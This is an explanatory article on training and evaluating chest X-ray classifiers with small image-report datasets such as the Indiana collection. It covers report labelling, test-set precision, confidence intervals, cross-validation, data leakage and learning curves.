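# Small image-report datasets for training medical image classifiers

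## What image-report datasets are and how classifiers are trained on them

An image-report dataset is a collection of medical imaging examinations, each paired with a radiologist's free-text report. Researchers use these datasets to train classifiers, programs that score how likely an image is to show a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Training requires many images labeled with the correct answer, and the reports keep the cost down because hospitals have already paid radiologists to write those answers in prose during routine care. Most of the public data consists of chest X-rays, in collections that range from a few hundred examinations to more than 200,000. In the smaller collections, the number of patients, the number of hospitals and the wording of the reports all limit what researchers can conclude from a trained classifier.

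### One examination and its label

The best-known small collection is the Indiana University chest X-ray collection, which the US National Library of Medicine distributes through its image search engine, Open-i. The report for examination 3994 is available on PubAnnotation, a public repository of annotated texts. The patient, a man with chest pain and a positive troponin test (a blood test for damage to the heart muscle), had one X-ray from the front and one from the side. The radiologist compared them with an earlier portable X-ray and noted "similar mild cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) and prominent blood vessels in the lungs, but no effusion (fluid around the lungs) and no pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). The closing summary, called the impression, is "Mild cardiomegaly with XXXX of early failure," where de-identification software replaced a word with XXXX.

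Before anyone can train a classifier on this examination, a person or a program has to reduce the paragraph to a yes or no for each finding. The answer is yes for cardiomegaly, making the examination a positive case, and no for effusion. For heart failure, the answer depends on the missing word, since "evidence" and "possibility" would give different answers. The word "similar" does not help a classifier, because it refers to an earlier scan that the collection does not contain.

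The collection drew 3,996 reports from the Indiana Network for Patient Care, a regional exchange of medical records, and 8,121 images from the archives of two hospital systems. The review *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)* lists 3,955 reports and 7,470 images in the usual release. Each report comes from a different patient. Software removed the identifying details from the text, and people checked the result. The software also removed some harmless words (in examination 3994, "x-ray" became "x-XXXX") and left a few findings unreadable. The images were harder to clean, and those of two patients still showed identifying details.

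Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues, in *Annotation of Chest Radiology Reports for Indexing and Retrieval*, describe how a clinician and a medical librarian each coded all 3,955 reports independently. They first marked each report as normal or abnormal, and 2,314 were abnormal. They then reread the abnormal reports and recorded the main findings, using a purpose-built list of 177 terms that drew on two standard medical vocabularies. A code starts with the finding, followed by its location and its size or degree, as in Opacity/lung/base/right/mild. By the same rules, examination 3994 should yield Cardiomegaly/mild. This second reading produced 6,519 terms, close to three per abnormal report. A small program listed the differences between the two readers, who resolved most of them together, and a third person decided the rest.

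Radiologists often hedge, so the coders needed rules for uncertain findings. They treated "probably", "likely", "consistent with", "compatible" and "most suggestive" as a yes. For example, they assigned the code Sarcoidosis to changes "compatible with" a known diagnosis of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. They gave most other hedged findings no code. One radiologist wrote that a blunted angle at the base of the left lung might represent either a persistent effusion or scarring. The coders recorded only the blunted angle, so a researcher who builds an effusion classifier from these codes will count that patient as having no effusion. The software had deleted the word "angle" from this report, but the coders could infer it. When they could not tell what a deleted word had been, they coded nothing.

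Labels also depend on which part of the report the labeller reads. *A Survey on Deep Learning and Explainability for Automatic Report Generation* (Messina, Pino and colleagues, 2020) reproduces another Indiana report, whose findings section describes a calcified granuloma, a small and usually harmless scar, in the right upper lung. Its impression reads "No acute cardiopulmonary process." Someone labelling from the impression alone would call the patient normal. Demner-Fushman and colleagues' coders used both sections but gave the impression more weight.

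All this work was done to support a search engine, which affected how the reports were coded. A full-text search of the reports for "tuberculosis" returns 58 of them, most of which mention the disease only to rule it out, while a search of the manual codes returns 2. The codes are therefore a far better record of what radiologists asserted than word matching is. They are a weaker record of what was absent, because the coders wrote down only the most important findings. When the coders later compared their work with the output of two indexing programs, they added 342 codes, mostly for long-standing changes in the bones. Demner-Fushman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.84 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This figure describes how similarly the two coders judged terms that software had proposed for 500 reports, not how similarly they coded the reports themselves.

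### Training, validation and testing

In *Abnormality Detection and Localization in Chest X-Rays using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Islam, Aowal and colleagues (2017) used Indiana images to train and test a classifier for cardiomegaly. They found 332 frontal X-rays with cardiomegaly and randomly selected the same number of normal ones. They put 282 images from each group into a training set, from which the classifier learns, and the other 50 into a test set, on which they measured its performance after training.

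A neural network is a long calculation with very many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes the pixels of an X-ray and calculates a probability *p* that the image shows cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). During training, the software compares *p* with the label and computes a penalty, usually −log *p* for a positive case and −log(1 − *p*) for any other. For a positive case, the penalty is about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9 and about 1.2 if *p* is 0.3. The software then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats the process many times over the whole training set. Because the penalty depends on the label rather than the patient's actual condition, a wrong label affects training as strongly as a correct one but shifts the parameters in the wrong direction.

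A few hundred images are too few to determine so many parameters. Islam and colleagues had 564 training images, far fewer than their networks had parameters, and they write that the individual classifiers always overfit. An overfitted network has learned peculiarities of its training images that do not recur in new patients, so it performs worse on new cases than on those it has seen. A common remedy is to start from a pretrained model. Islam and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, froze the earlier layers and added a new final layer for the X-ray task. *Deep Learning for Grading Cardiomegaly Severity* (2018), which also used Indiana images, chose pretraining images closer to the task, training a network on a very large set of chest X-rays and then adapting it to cardiomegaly.

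Researchers normally keep a third group of cases, the validation set, for decisions such as which network to use, when to stop training and what score counts as a yes. They leave the test set untouched until the end. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) follows the standard pattern on a large chest X-ray collection, with 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. It splits the data by patient rather than by image, so that no patient's X-rays appear in two sets. Otherwise a network could do well on the test by recognising something particular to a patient it had already seen. The Indiana collection has one examination per patient, so it mostly avoids this problem as long as the front and side views of the same chest stay in the same set.

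Small datasets are hard to split into training, validation and test sets. A tenth of Indiana's 332 cardiomegaly images is only 33, which is little to base decisions on, and every image set aside for validation leaves one fewer for training or testing. In practice, some studies do not clearly separate validation from testing. *Cross Modal Global Local Representation Learning from Radiology Reports* (2023) divides 3,279 frontal Indiana images into 2,552 for training and 727 others, which it describes as the original validation images in one place and as the test set in another. Islam and colleagues split their images into only two sets. They trained 24 networks and measured combinations of them on the same 100 test images, and any combination chosen because it did best on those images will look better than it is.

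### What the scores count

The most common summary of a classifier's performance is the AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Islam and colleagues report an AUC of 0.9728 for the average of six networks. Their test set of 50 enlarged and 50 normal hearts gives 2,500 pairs of one enlarged and one normal heart, so this AUC means the enlarged heart scored higher in 2,432 of them.

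AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases. Using the classifier also requires choosing a threshold above which it flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases it flags, and specificity is the share of cases without the finding that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. At a low threshold suited to screening, the combined model flagged 49 of the 50 enlarged hearts (98% sensitivity) and cleared 41 of the 50 normal ones (82% specificity). At a higher threshold, it flagged 43 of the enlarged hearts (86%) and cleared 49 of the normal ones (98%).

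The chance that a flagged patient has the finding depends on how common the finding is, so neither figure gives it. The researchers chose the test set so that half the patients had cardiomegaly, but in the whole Indiana collection the share is about one in twelve. Among 1,200 patients with that share, the screening threshold would flag 98 of the 100 with enlarged hearts and 198 of the 1,100 without, so only a third of the flags would be correct. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that the X-rays of all 1,100 are as unremarkable as the normal ones in the test, and the coders found something abnormal in more than half of the collection's reports.

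### Saliency maps

The last product of the pipeline is a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the X-ray that shows how much each region contributed to the classifier's output. Islam and colleagues made theirs by sliding a black square across the image and recording where the predicted probability fell most. For cardiomegaly, or an enlarged heart, the maps highlighted the heart and the area just around it. This surprised them because the standard diagnostic rule compares the width of the heart with the width of the chest. They concluded that the heart's shape was probably enough for the network to detect the condition and that the lungs mattered less.

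*Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (2026) reports similar-looking maps from Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method, with strong activation along the borders of the heart. It draws the opposite conclusion, that its model had learned to judge the size of the heart relative to the chest. A bright patch over the heart is compatible with both readings, because the map shows a location but not what the network computes from the pixels there. The paper also cautions that no radiologist systematically checked whether its maps matched real clinical features.

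Maps can still expose a gross error. *Chest Disease Detection In X-Ray Images Using Deep Learning Classification Method* (2025) reports that for some X-rays its classifier relied on features outside the lungs, including the masks that covered patients' identifying details. The masks were characteristic of certain classes in the data, so they predicted the label without being evidence of disease. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Many of the normal images in the same dataset came from children, so the classifier could also use signs of a patient's age as a shortcut.

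### How small is small

Researchers most often compare Indiana's collection with MIMIC-CXR, which has about 50 times as many images. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) assembled MIMIC-CXR from patients of one Boston hospital's emergency department and described it in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*. Stanford's CheXpert is similarly prominent, but for its first five years it included only images and labels. Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) released the reports in *CheXpert Plus*. ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, has labels but no reports. PadChest, from a hospital in Alicante, has reports in Spanish.

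| Collection | Patients | Images | Reports released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 3,955 | 7,470 | 3,955 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 30,805 | 112,120 | None |
| PadChest | 67,625 | 160,868 | 109,931 (Spanish) |
| CheXpert, 2019 release | 65,240 | 224,316 | None |
| CheXpert Plus, 2024 | 64,725 | 223,228 | 187,711 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 65,379 | 377,110 | 227,835 |

A classifier for a given finding depends on the positive cases, and the gap between the datasets is wider in those than in the totals. Islam and colleagues found 332 frontal images with cardiomegaly in the Indiana collection and 45 with pulmonary edema, which is fluid in the lungs. The corresponding counts in CheXpert Plus, which cover all views, are 26,996 and 52,245.

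Those larger counts come from software, because coding so many reports by hand would take too long. Indiana's coders needed about 5 minutes for a normal report and 10 to 20 for an abnormal one. Even at 5 minutes each, one reader would need about 19,000 hours to code the MIMIC-CXR reports. Chambon and colleagues found that software-extracted labels match the text of the reports much better than they match what radiologists see in the images. Hand coding is therefore one real advantage of a small collection over a large one, though Indiana's hand-coded labels also come from reports.

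### Why researchers still use small collections

Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Radiology Report Generation*, reviewed research on programs that write radiology reports and counted 50 articles that used the Indiana data, against 45 for MIMIC-CXR. They attributed the Indiana collection's popularity to its easy access and small size, which lets a team test an idea quickly. Anyone can download it, whereas researchers who want MIMIC-CXR have to register, complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. They also need the storage and computing power for 377,110 images.

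For many diseases, no single hospital could assemble a large collection. A condition that affects one patient in 10,000 would turn up about 20 times in 200,000 examinations. Language and type of scan narrow the choice further. The public datasets that Messina and colleagues list include 410 mammograms with 115 reports in Portuguese, 400 photographs of the retina, and a kidney biopsy dataset, then awaiting release, with 144 reports. Sloan and colleagues add a COVID-19 dataset with 728 CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray scans) and a private Japanese set of 1,083 liver scans. CT-RATE, released in 2024, contains 25,692 chest CT examinations with English reports and is described as the first large-scale collection of its kind beyond ordinary chest X-rays, but it offers little to a team working on liver scans in Japanese.

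### Three different limits

A small dataset can restrict what the model learns. When Islam and colleagues varied the number of training images for cardiomegaly, accuracy was lower and more erratic with fewer than 50 images per class and levelled off at about 200. This result is encouraging, but cardiomegaly is a large and obvious finding, and the test images came from the same collection. The result does not carry over to patients unlike those in the collection. According to Sloan and colleagues, the Indiana examinations all come from outpatients, so they lack the portable X-rays and central lines (tubes in large veins) that are common in very sick patients, and adding more Indiana outpatients would not supply them.

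How well anyone can measure the model's performance depends on the test set. For pulmonary edema, Islam and colleagues trained on 30 positive images and tested on 15, so one missed case lowers sensitivity by almost seven percentage points. They repeated the experiment over 15 random splits. One network averaged an AUC of 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and another averaged 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.06. They ranked the first network best for edema and a different one best for cardiomegaly, and concluded that different abnormalities call for different networks. Both edema networks may be good, but the test is too small to support that conclusion, because the gaps are about 0.01 and the standard deviations are several times larger.

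Claims about a classifier's explanations need their own evidence. A saliency map applies only to the network it was made from, and a second network trained on the same images may score equally well while relying on different regions. Researchers also need someone to mark the correct region on the image so they can check the map against it, and Indiana reports note an enlarged heart without tracing its outline. Islam and colleagues inspected maps for 50 enlarged and 50 normal hearts and judged them consistent in most cases, but found that the method failed for small findings such as lung nodules and broken bones.

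## Statistical theory: how precisely a small test set measures performance

A classifier's score on a test set estimates how well it would do on all patients of the same kind, and a different few hundred patients would give a somewhat different score. Statistical theory predicts how large that difference is likely to be, so researchers can work out a test's precision before training the classifier. With a collection of a few thousand examinations, the precision is usually poor because only a few dozen of the test patients have the finding.

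### Positive cases and the AUC

Suppose a researcher uses Indiana's 3,955 reports to study a finding that appears in 3% of them, or about 119 patients. The finding is rarer in that collection than an enlarged heart but more common than pulmonary edema. If the researcher sets aside 20% of the patients for testing, the test set has 791 patients, about 24 with the finding and 767 without it.

The AUC compares each of the 24 positive cases with each of the 767 cases without the finding, which makes 18,408 pairs. Because these pairs share cases, they provide less information than the same number of independent pairs would. If the classifier gives one unusual positive case a score near zero, that case loses almost all of its 767 comparisons, and the AUC falls by about 0.04. An unusual case without the finding can lose only 24 comparisons, which lowers the AUC by about 0.001.

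Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 that takes this overlap into account. It gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured AUC and the true one. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of blood tests in patients with acute lung failure, sets it out as follows:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

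Here A is the AUC, n₁ is the number of positive cases and n₀ is the number of negative cases. Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, which the formula approximates as A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives, approximated as 2A²/(1 + A).

For an AUC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and A² is 0.7225. With 24 positives and 767 negatives, the three terms in the square brackets come to 0.13, 0.38 and 44.87. Dividing their sum by 18,408 gives 0.00247, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.050. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 0.75 to 0.95. This range corresponds to misranking between one in four and one in twenty positive-negative pairs.

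The last term makes up 99% of the total. Because n₀ appears in both that term and the divisor, it almost cancels. This leaves roughly (Q₂ − A²)/n₁, which depends only on the number of positives. The table applies the same formula to other test sets, all with a measured AUC of 0.85.

| Test set | Positives | Other cases | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of Indiana | 24 | 767 | 0.050 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
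| Twice the other cases | 24 | 1,534 | 0.050 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Twice the positives | 48 | 767 | 0.035 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| All of Indiana | 119 | 3,836 | 0.022 | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| About 12,000 patients | 360 | 11,640 | 0.013 | 0.825 to 0.875 |

A team could use the whole Indiana collection as a test set only if it trained its classifier on other data. Even then, the interval would be 0.09 wide, and narrowing it to 0.05 would require about three times as many patients as the collection has.

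How narrow an interval needs to be is a matter of judgement. In the acute lung failure study, an expected AUC of 0.75 with 41 positives and 152 negatives gave a standard error of 0.047 and an interval of 0.66 to 0.84, which the researchers considered precise enough to be clinically meaningful. That standard is generous, because a test at the bottom of the range misranks about one in three pairs of a positive and a negative case, while a test at the top misranks about one in six.

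The formula is less reliable with very few cases. For pulmonary edema, Islam and colleagues tested on 15 positive images, and one of their networks averaged an AUC of 0.94. If they also tested on 15 normal images, the formula gives a standard error of 0.046, close to the standard deviation of 0.04 they saw across random splits. But the 95% interval would run from 0.85 to 1.03, which extends past the maximum possible AUC of 1.

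### Sensitivity

Sensitivity depends on the positive cases alone. If the classifier flags 20 of the 24, the measured sensitivity is 0.83. One standard way of putting an interval around such a proportion is the Wilson interval, which contains every true value that would make the observed count reasonably unsurprising. For a measured proportion p in n cases, its ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

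With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a sensitivity of 20 out of 24 has an interval of 0.64 to 0.93, so the classifier may miss as few as one in fourteen patients with the finding or more than one in three. Specificity is measured much more precisely because the test set has 767 patients without the finding. If the classifier correctly labels 690 of them negative, or 90%, the interval is 0.88 to 0.92. Reporting both figures to two decimal places makes them look equally precise, even though the interval for sensitivity is several times wider.

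A simpler formula, the Wald interval, is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). It fails when a classifier does very well on a small test. If the classifier flags all 24 positives, the Wald interval shrinks to the single value 1, even though 24 patients are too few to show that it would never miss one. The Wilson interval runs from 0.86 to 1.

Chance also affects how many positives end up in the test set. A random 20% split of this collection would usually put between 15 and 32 of the 119 positives there. Researchers can avoid this variation by stratifying, which means splitting the positives and the other cases separately in the same proportion.

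Calculations for both AUC and sensitivity require independent cases. Most Indiana patients have a front view and a side view, so counting images instead of patients can turn 24 positives into 48. This lowers the calculated standard error from 0.050 to 0.035 without adding any patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a meta-analysis that used the Hanley-McNeil formula for studies that reported no uncertainty, gives the same warning about studies that count several lesions from one patient.

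### Testing the intervals themselves

A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the formulas and computer methods for computing intervals are approximations. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these methods work on medical images. It used 12 classification tasks and 12 segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines something such as a tumour. Each group of tasks had 19 trained models, for a total of 456 combinations of model and task.

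Nobody knows a model's true performance on real patients, so André and colleagues built artificial populations in which they could calculate it. For each combination, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's real results and treated that distribution as the whole population. They drew 10,000 test sets of each size from it and computed an interval from each set. Coverage was the share of intervals that contained the true value, and width was the average distance between an interval's two ends. Test set sizes ranged from 10 to 250 cases and, for some measures, reached 1,000 or more.

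Good coverage did not require many cases. The most dependable general method in André and colleagues' study was the percentile bootstrap, which redraws the test set many times from its own cases, allowing repeats, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores. For AUC, its intervals typically reached 92.5% coverage with about 25 cases. For balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class, they needed about 50. For plain accuracy with only 10 cases, the Wilson interval did better than any bootstrap method. Its coverage was typically close to 95%, but the intervals were about 0.5 wide, which is too wide to be useful.

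Narrow intervals took far more data. Balanced accuracy typically needed about 1,000 cases for a width of 0.05, and AUC intervals were still wider than that at 1,000 cases. A quarter of the segmentation combinations reached that width with fewer than 50. André and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of information in each image. A classifier is either right or wrong about an image, whereas a segmentation score combines the results from thousands of pixels. They therefore conclude that a study may need from a few dozen to several thousand cases for an interval that is both reliable and precise.

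The Hanley-McNeil formula gives similar numbers for AUC. At an AUC of 0.85, a 95% confidence interval with a total width of 0.05 requires about 920 cases if half are positive and about 12,000 if only 3% are positive. A general rule for the number of test images is therefore of little use for rare findings.

Rare classes also caused most of the worst coverage failures. With 50 test cases, every combination in which the bootstrap interval for accuracy had unusually bad coverage came from an imbalanced dataset, as did 18 of the 23 failures for balanced accuracy. A test set of 50 patients for a finding with 3% prevalence would contain one or two positives. The bootstrap only resamples these patients, so it cannot show how other positives might differ.

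### Comparing two classifiers

Most papers compare a new method with older ones and claim that the new one is better. This claim depends on the difference between two uncertain scores, and that difference is often much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many patients a study needs to distinguish two AUCs. They assumed equal numbers of patients with and without the disease and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A study needs 909 to 3,709 patients in each group to tell an AUC of 0.82 from 0.80, and 36 to 142 to tell 0.90 from 0.80. It needs the fewest when the two tests produce continuous scores that agree closely across patients, because an unusually difficult patient then lowers both AUCs and has little effect on the difference between them.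 The Indiana example has only 24 positives, fewer than the 36 needed in even the easiest of these cases.

Published studies often claim smaller gains than that. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers, 126 on classification and the rest on segmentation, from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% bolded the best method's results to support a claim that it outperformed the others, but only 13% of the classification papers tested for statistical significance. The median classification test set had 500 images, and the median gain in accuracy over the runner-up was 0.01, which is five images in a test set of that size.

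Christodoulou and colleagues then calculated the probability that the runner-up was really at least as good as the winner, given the published results. They used a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the two accuracies and updates it with the data. The calculation depends on the images that only one classifier gets right, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better.

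Suppose two classifiers are correct on 80% and 79% of 500 images, and both are correct on the same 67%. The higher-scoring one is then the only one correct on 13% of the images (65), and the other is the only one correct on 12% (60). The evidence that the higher-scoring classifier is better is about as strong as the evidence that a coin favors heads after 65 heads in 125 tosses. The method gives a probability of about 33% that the lower-scoring classifier is at least as good.

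The probability of a false claim depends heavily on the 67% of images that both classifiers get right, a figure papers almost never report. In the example, if the better classifier gets right everything the other one does, the score becomes 5 to 0 and the probability drops below 2%. If the two overlap as little as their accuracies allow, it is about 36%. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the figure by running five network designs on 12 other medical imaging tasks. The median share of images that two networks both got right was 67%, and the middle half of the values lay between 47% and 83%. When a value was impossible for a pair of accuracies, they used the nearest possible one.

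Using the median agreement, Christodoulou and colleagues found that 86% of the classification papers had more than a 5% probability of a false claim, and 58% had more than a 30% probability. They repeated the calculation with the lower and upper quartiles and concluded that the overall pattern held. A claim with a 10% probability of being false is still probably true, so the result does not mean that 86% of the claims are false. The percentages also cover only the 43 papers that reported the accuracies and test set sizes the method requires. The result is good evidence that claims of small improvements at this conference were poorly supported, but it is a weak basis for dismissing any single paper because it relies on an assumed level of agreement.

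Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that researchers need a test set at least eight times the median, or about 4,000 images, to support a gain of 0.01. In the example above, even 4,000 images would leave a 10% probability that the runner-up is as good, and reducing it to 5% would take nearly 7,000. The Indiana dataset has fewer than 4,000 patients, so testing on a fifth of it cannot establish a gain of 0.01. The same problem arises when researchers compare two saliency methods on a small set of marked images.

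### Cross-validation

Researchers can get more test data from a small collection by testing on every patient once. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the patients into five equal groups, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each group has been the test set. They report the average of the five scores. In the Indiana example, this would test the classifier on all 119 positives instead of 24.

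The average is still uncertain. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated datasets on which a classifier had a true accuracy of about 75%, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. With 100 cases, the two often differed by around ten percentage points, much as in earlier experiments on real brain scans. A binomial calculation gives an error of about seven points for 100 cases, which Varoquaux calls a best case because it leaves out the variation from training. The median brain-imaging study in the reviews Varoquaux collected had 89 cases.

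The spread of the five scores understates the uncertainty, because any two of the five training sets share most of their patients, and each patient in one test set helps to train the other four models. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars computed from the spread across folds were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, found that the standard intervals can contain the true value far less often than they should. They propose a nested procedure, with further rounds of cross-validation inside each training set, to estimate the uncertainty better. Bayle, Bayle and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, derived intervals that are correct for large samples, so they are less useful for a dataset with 119 positives.

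Repeating the procedure with new random splits does reduce the uncertainty. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the variance of the average score over K random splits as:

Variance = σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

In this formula, σ² is the variance of the score from a single split, and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits, which tend to rise and fall together because they reuse the same patients. Adding splits shrinks the σ² term towards zero, but the total variance never drops below τ. A common approximation sets τ to σ² times the share of patients in the test set. With 20% of patients in each test set, averaging over 20 splits would then cut the variance to 24% of σ². In the Indiana example, the standard error of the AUC would fall from 0.050 to about 0.024.

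Eve and colleagues found that the benefit is often larger. They took small study sets from large public collections and used the remaining data to measure each model's true performance almost exactly. On images of lymph node tissue and on online reviews, 20 splits gave as much precision as a single test set up to about 11 times as large, even though the whole study set was only five times the size of the test set. This is possible because networks trained on different splits make partly different mistakes on the same patients, and averaging cancels some of them out. In simulations, methods whose results changed little from one training set to the next gained less. Even 200 splits gave them only as much precision as a single test set about 5 times as large. Retraining a network several times on one fixed split also averages out some of its mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the error due to which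 patients happen to be in the test set.

These averages measure a training procedure. Bates and colleagues proved, for a standard form of linear regression, that cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets from the same population, rather than the error of the particular model being studied. That average is useful to a researcher asking which network design suits a small dataset. A hospital that plans to install one trained network needs a separate test of that network, because some training runs go badly wrong and the average combines them with the successful ones.

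Uncertainty is most misleading when researchers try many versions of a method and report the best. Varoquaux took brain scans recorded while a person looked at faces and places, and reversed the labels in half of the recording sessions so that no method should have beaten 50%. He then ran almost 50 common combinations of analysis choices. With all 12 sessions, the accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%, but with four sessions the best reached 71%. Cross-validation protects against this only if the researcher makes every choice again inside each training set, without looking at the test cases.

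### Leakage through repeated patients and wording

Leakage occurs when training uses information that should not have been available until the test. It raises the score, and averaging over more splits does not correct this. Christodoulou and colleagues give the example of adjusting the brightness and contrast of images using statistics from the whole dataset before splitting it. A more obvious source is having the same patient's X-rays in both the training and test sets, so in cross-validation researchers have to keep each patient's images together in every split.

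Indiana has only one examination per patient, but some of its reports have identical text. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, counted only 2,842 distinct texts in the 3,599 reports they used, so 757 reports, about a fifth, duplicate a text already in the set. This is not surprising, because radiologists describe many unremarkable chests in the same few sentences.

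Cheng and colleagues trained a language model to check whether a report agrees with the scores from an image classifier. They put 2,520 patients in the training set and 1,079 in the test set, but did not check whether the same wording appeared in both. If two patients share a report and one of them is in the test set, there is a 70% chance that the other is in the training set. If more than two patients share a report, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is higher. The language model may therefore have been trained on exact copies of some of its test reports. Researchers can prevent this by assigning all patients with the same report text to the same set.

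The duplicate reports matter less for a classifier that uses only images, because two patients with identical reports still have different X-rays. They matter for any model that processes or generates reports, including the programs that extract labels. Because of the duplicates, 1,000 test reports contain fewer than 1,000 independent examples of how radiologists write.

Accounting for this kind of overlap can widen the interval considerably. Cheng and colleagues built their main test from 131 groups of four questions, but the groups shared reports and scores so often that they formed only 28 unconnected clusters. A simple keyword program answered all four questions correctly in 56.5% of the groups. If the 131 groups were independent, the 95% interval would be about 48% to 65%. Cheng and colleagues resampled whole clusters instead and got 37% to 64%.

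A pretrained model can introduce leakage. The image classifier that Cheng and colleagues used was trained partly on Indiana X-rays, so its scores on the test patients did not measure its performance on unfamiliar images. This did not affect their comparison between the language model and the keyword program, since both received the same scores from the classifier. But it would invalidate a claim about how well the classifier performs on new patients, no matter how carefully the collection was split.

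### Errors outside the interval

Every interval in this section describes sampling error, the variation that comes from which patients happened to be in the test set. Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, makes the general point that such error bars describe precision rather than accuracy. They show how closely repeated measurements would agree, not how close those measurements are to the true value.

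When labels are wrong in a consistent direction, as Eve and colleagues note, the test measures agreement with the labelling method instead of true performance. If the Indiana patient with the blunted angle did have an effusion, a classifier that detects it is marked wrong, because the coders' rule for hedged findings gave that patient no effusion code. Coding thousands more reports by the same rule would repeat the mistake, and such errors can move the measured AUC up or down.

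The calculations also assume that the test patients are a random sample of the people to whom the result will apply, which for the Indiana data means outpatients. Testing on 100 times as many outpatients would narrow the interval around an AUC of 0.85 from about ±0.10 to ±0.01, but the AUC at a hospital with different patients could still fall outside that interval.

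## Training experiments: how performance changes with the number of cases

A larger test set makes the measurement of a classifier's performance more precise but doesn't improve the classifier. Performance depends partly on the number of training cases, and researchers have to determine by experiment how many a classifier needs to learn a given finding. In a learning-curve experiment, they set aside one test set, draw training sets of increasing size from the remaining cases, and train a new classifier on each. They then plot the test scores against the number of training cases. A small training set may by chance include patients whose cases are unusually helpful or unhelpful for training, so careful researchers repeat each size with several random draws.

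The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens. A power law often fits this shape:

AUC(n) = a − b/n^c

Here n is the number of training cases. Some researchers count all images, and others count only positives. The ceiling, a, is the AUC that the classifier would approach with unlimited data of the same kind. The remaining gap to the ceiling is b/n^c, where b sets the size of the gap and c sets how fast it closes. Ten times as many cases divide the gap by 10^c.

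Suppose a is 0.92, b is 0.5 and c is 0.5. The formula gives an AUC of 0.82 with 25 cases, 0.87 with 100 and 0.895 with 400. Each fourfold increase halves the gap, so the first 75 extra cases add 0.05 and the next 300 add only 0.025. Solving the formula for n gives the number of cases needed to reach a target AUC, T:

n = [b/(a − T)]^(1/c)

In this example, an AUC of 0.90 takes 625 cases and 0.91 takes 2,500. No number of cases is enough for 0.92.

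### Does performance level off at 20,000 images?

The usual baseline for chest X-rays is a pneumothorax experiment published in 2022 by a team in Singapore. The team merged ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert into a pool of 291,454 images and trained three network designs on increasingly large subsets. They tested every model on 525 emergency department X-rays from outside both collections. The AUC rose fastest between 2,000 and 20,000 training images but kept rising after that.

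| Network | AUC, 20,000 images | AUC, 291,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| EfficientNet | 0.92 | 0.98 |

ResNet-50's share of misranked pairs fell from 14% to 5%. The choice of network mattered about as much as the amount of data. EfficientNet trained on 20,000 images nearly matched DenseNet-121 trained on 291,000.

Dunnmon, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Automated Classification of Chest Radiographs*, found almost no gain from training on more than 20,000 images. They trained networks to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, using 216,431 images, each labeled by the attending radiologist. On 533 held-out images, the AUC was 0.84 after training on 2,000 images, 0.95 after 20,000 and 0.96 after 200,000. Health Imaging's *Stanford researchers find more data isn’t better when training AI* reported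 that the team called the last improvement "marginal" and wanted the results validated in other patient populations.

A power law through these three points has a ceiling of about 0.96 and a c of about 1. The ceiling is fairly certain, but c could be anything above 0.7 because of rounding in the published AUCs alone. The change in AUC at the last step was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the extra images were useless. With 533 test images, the standard error is at least about 0.01, which is as large as the change.

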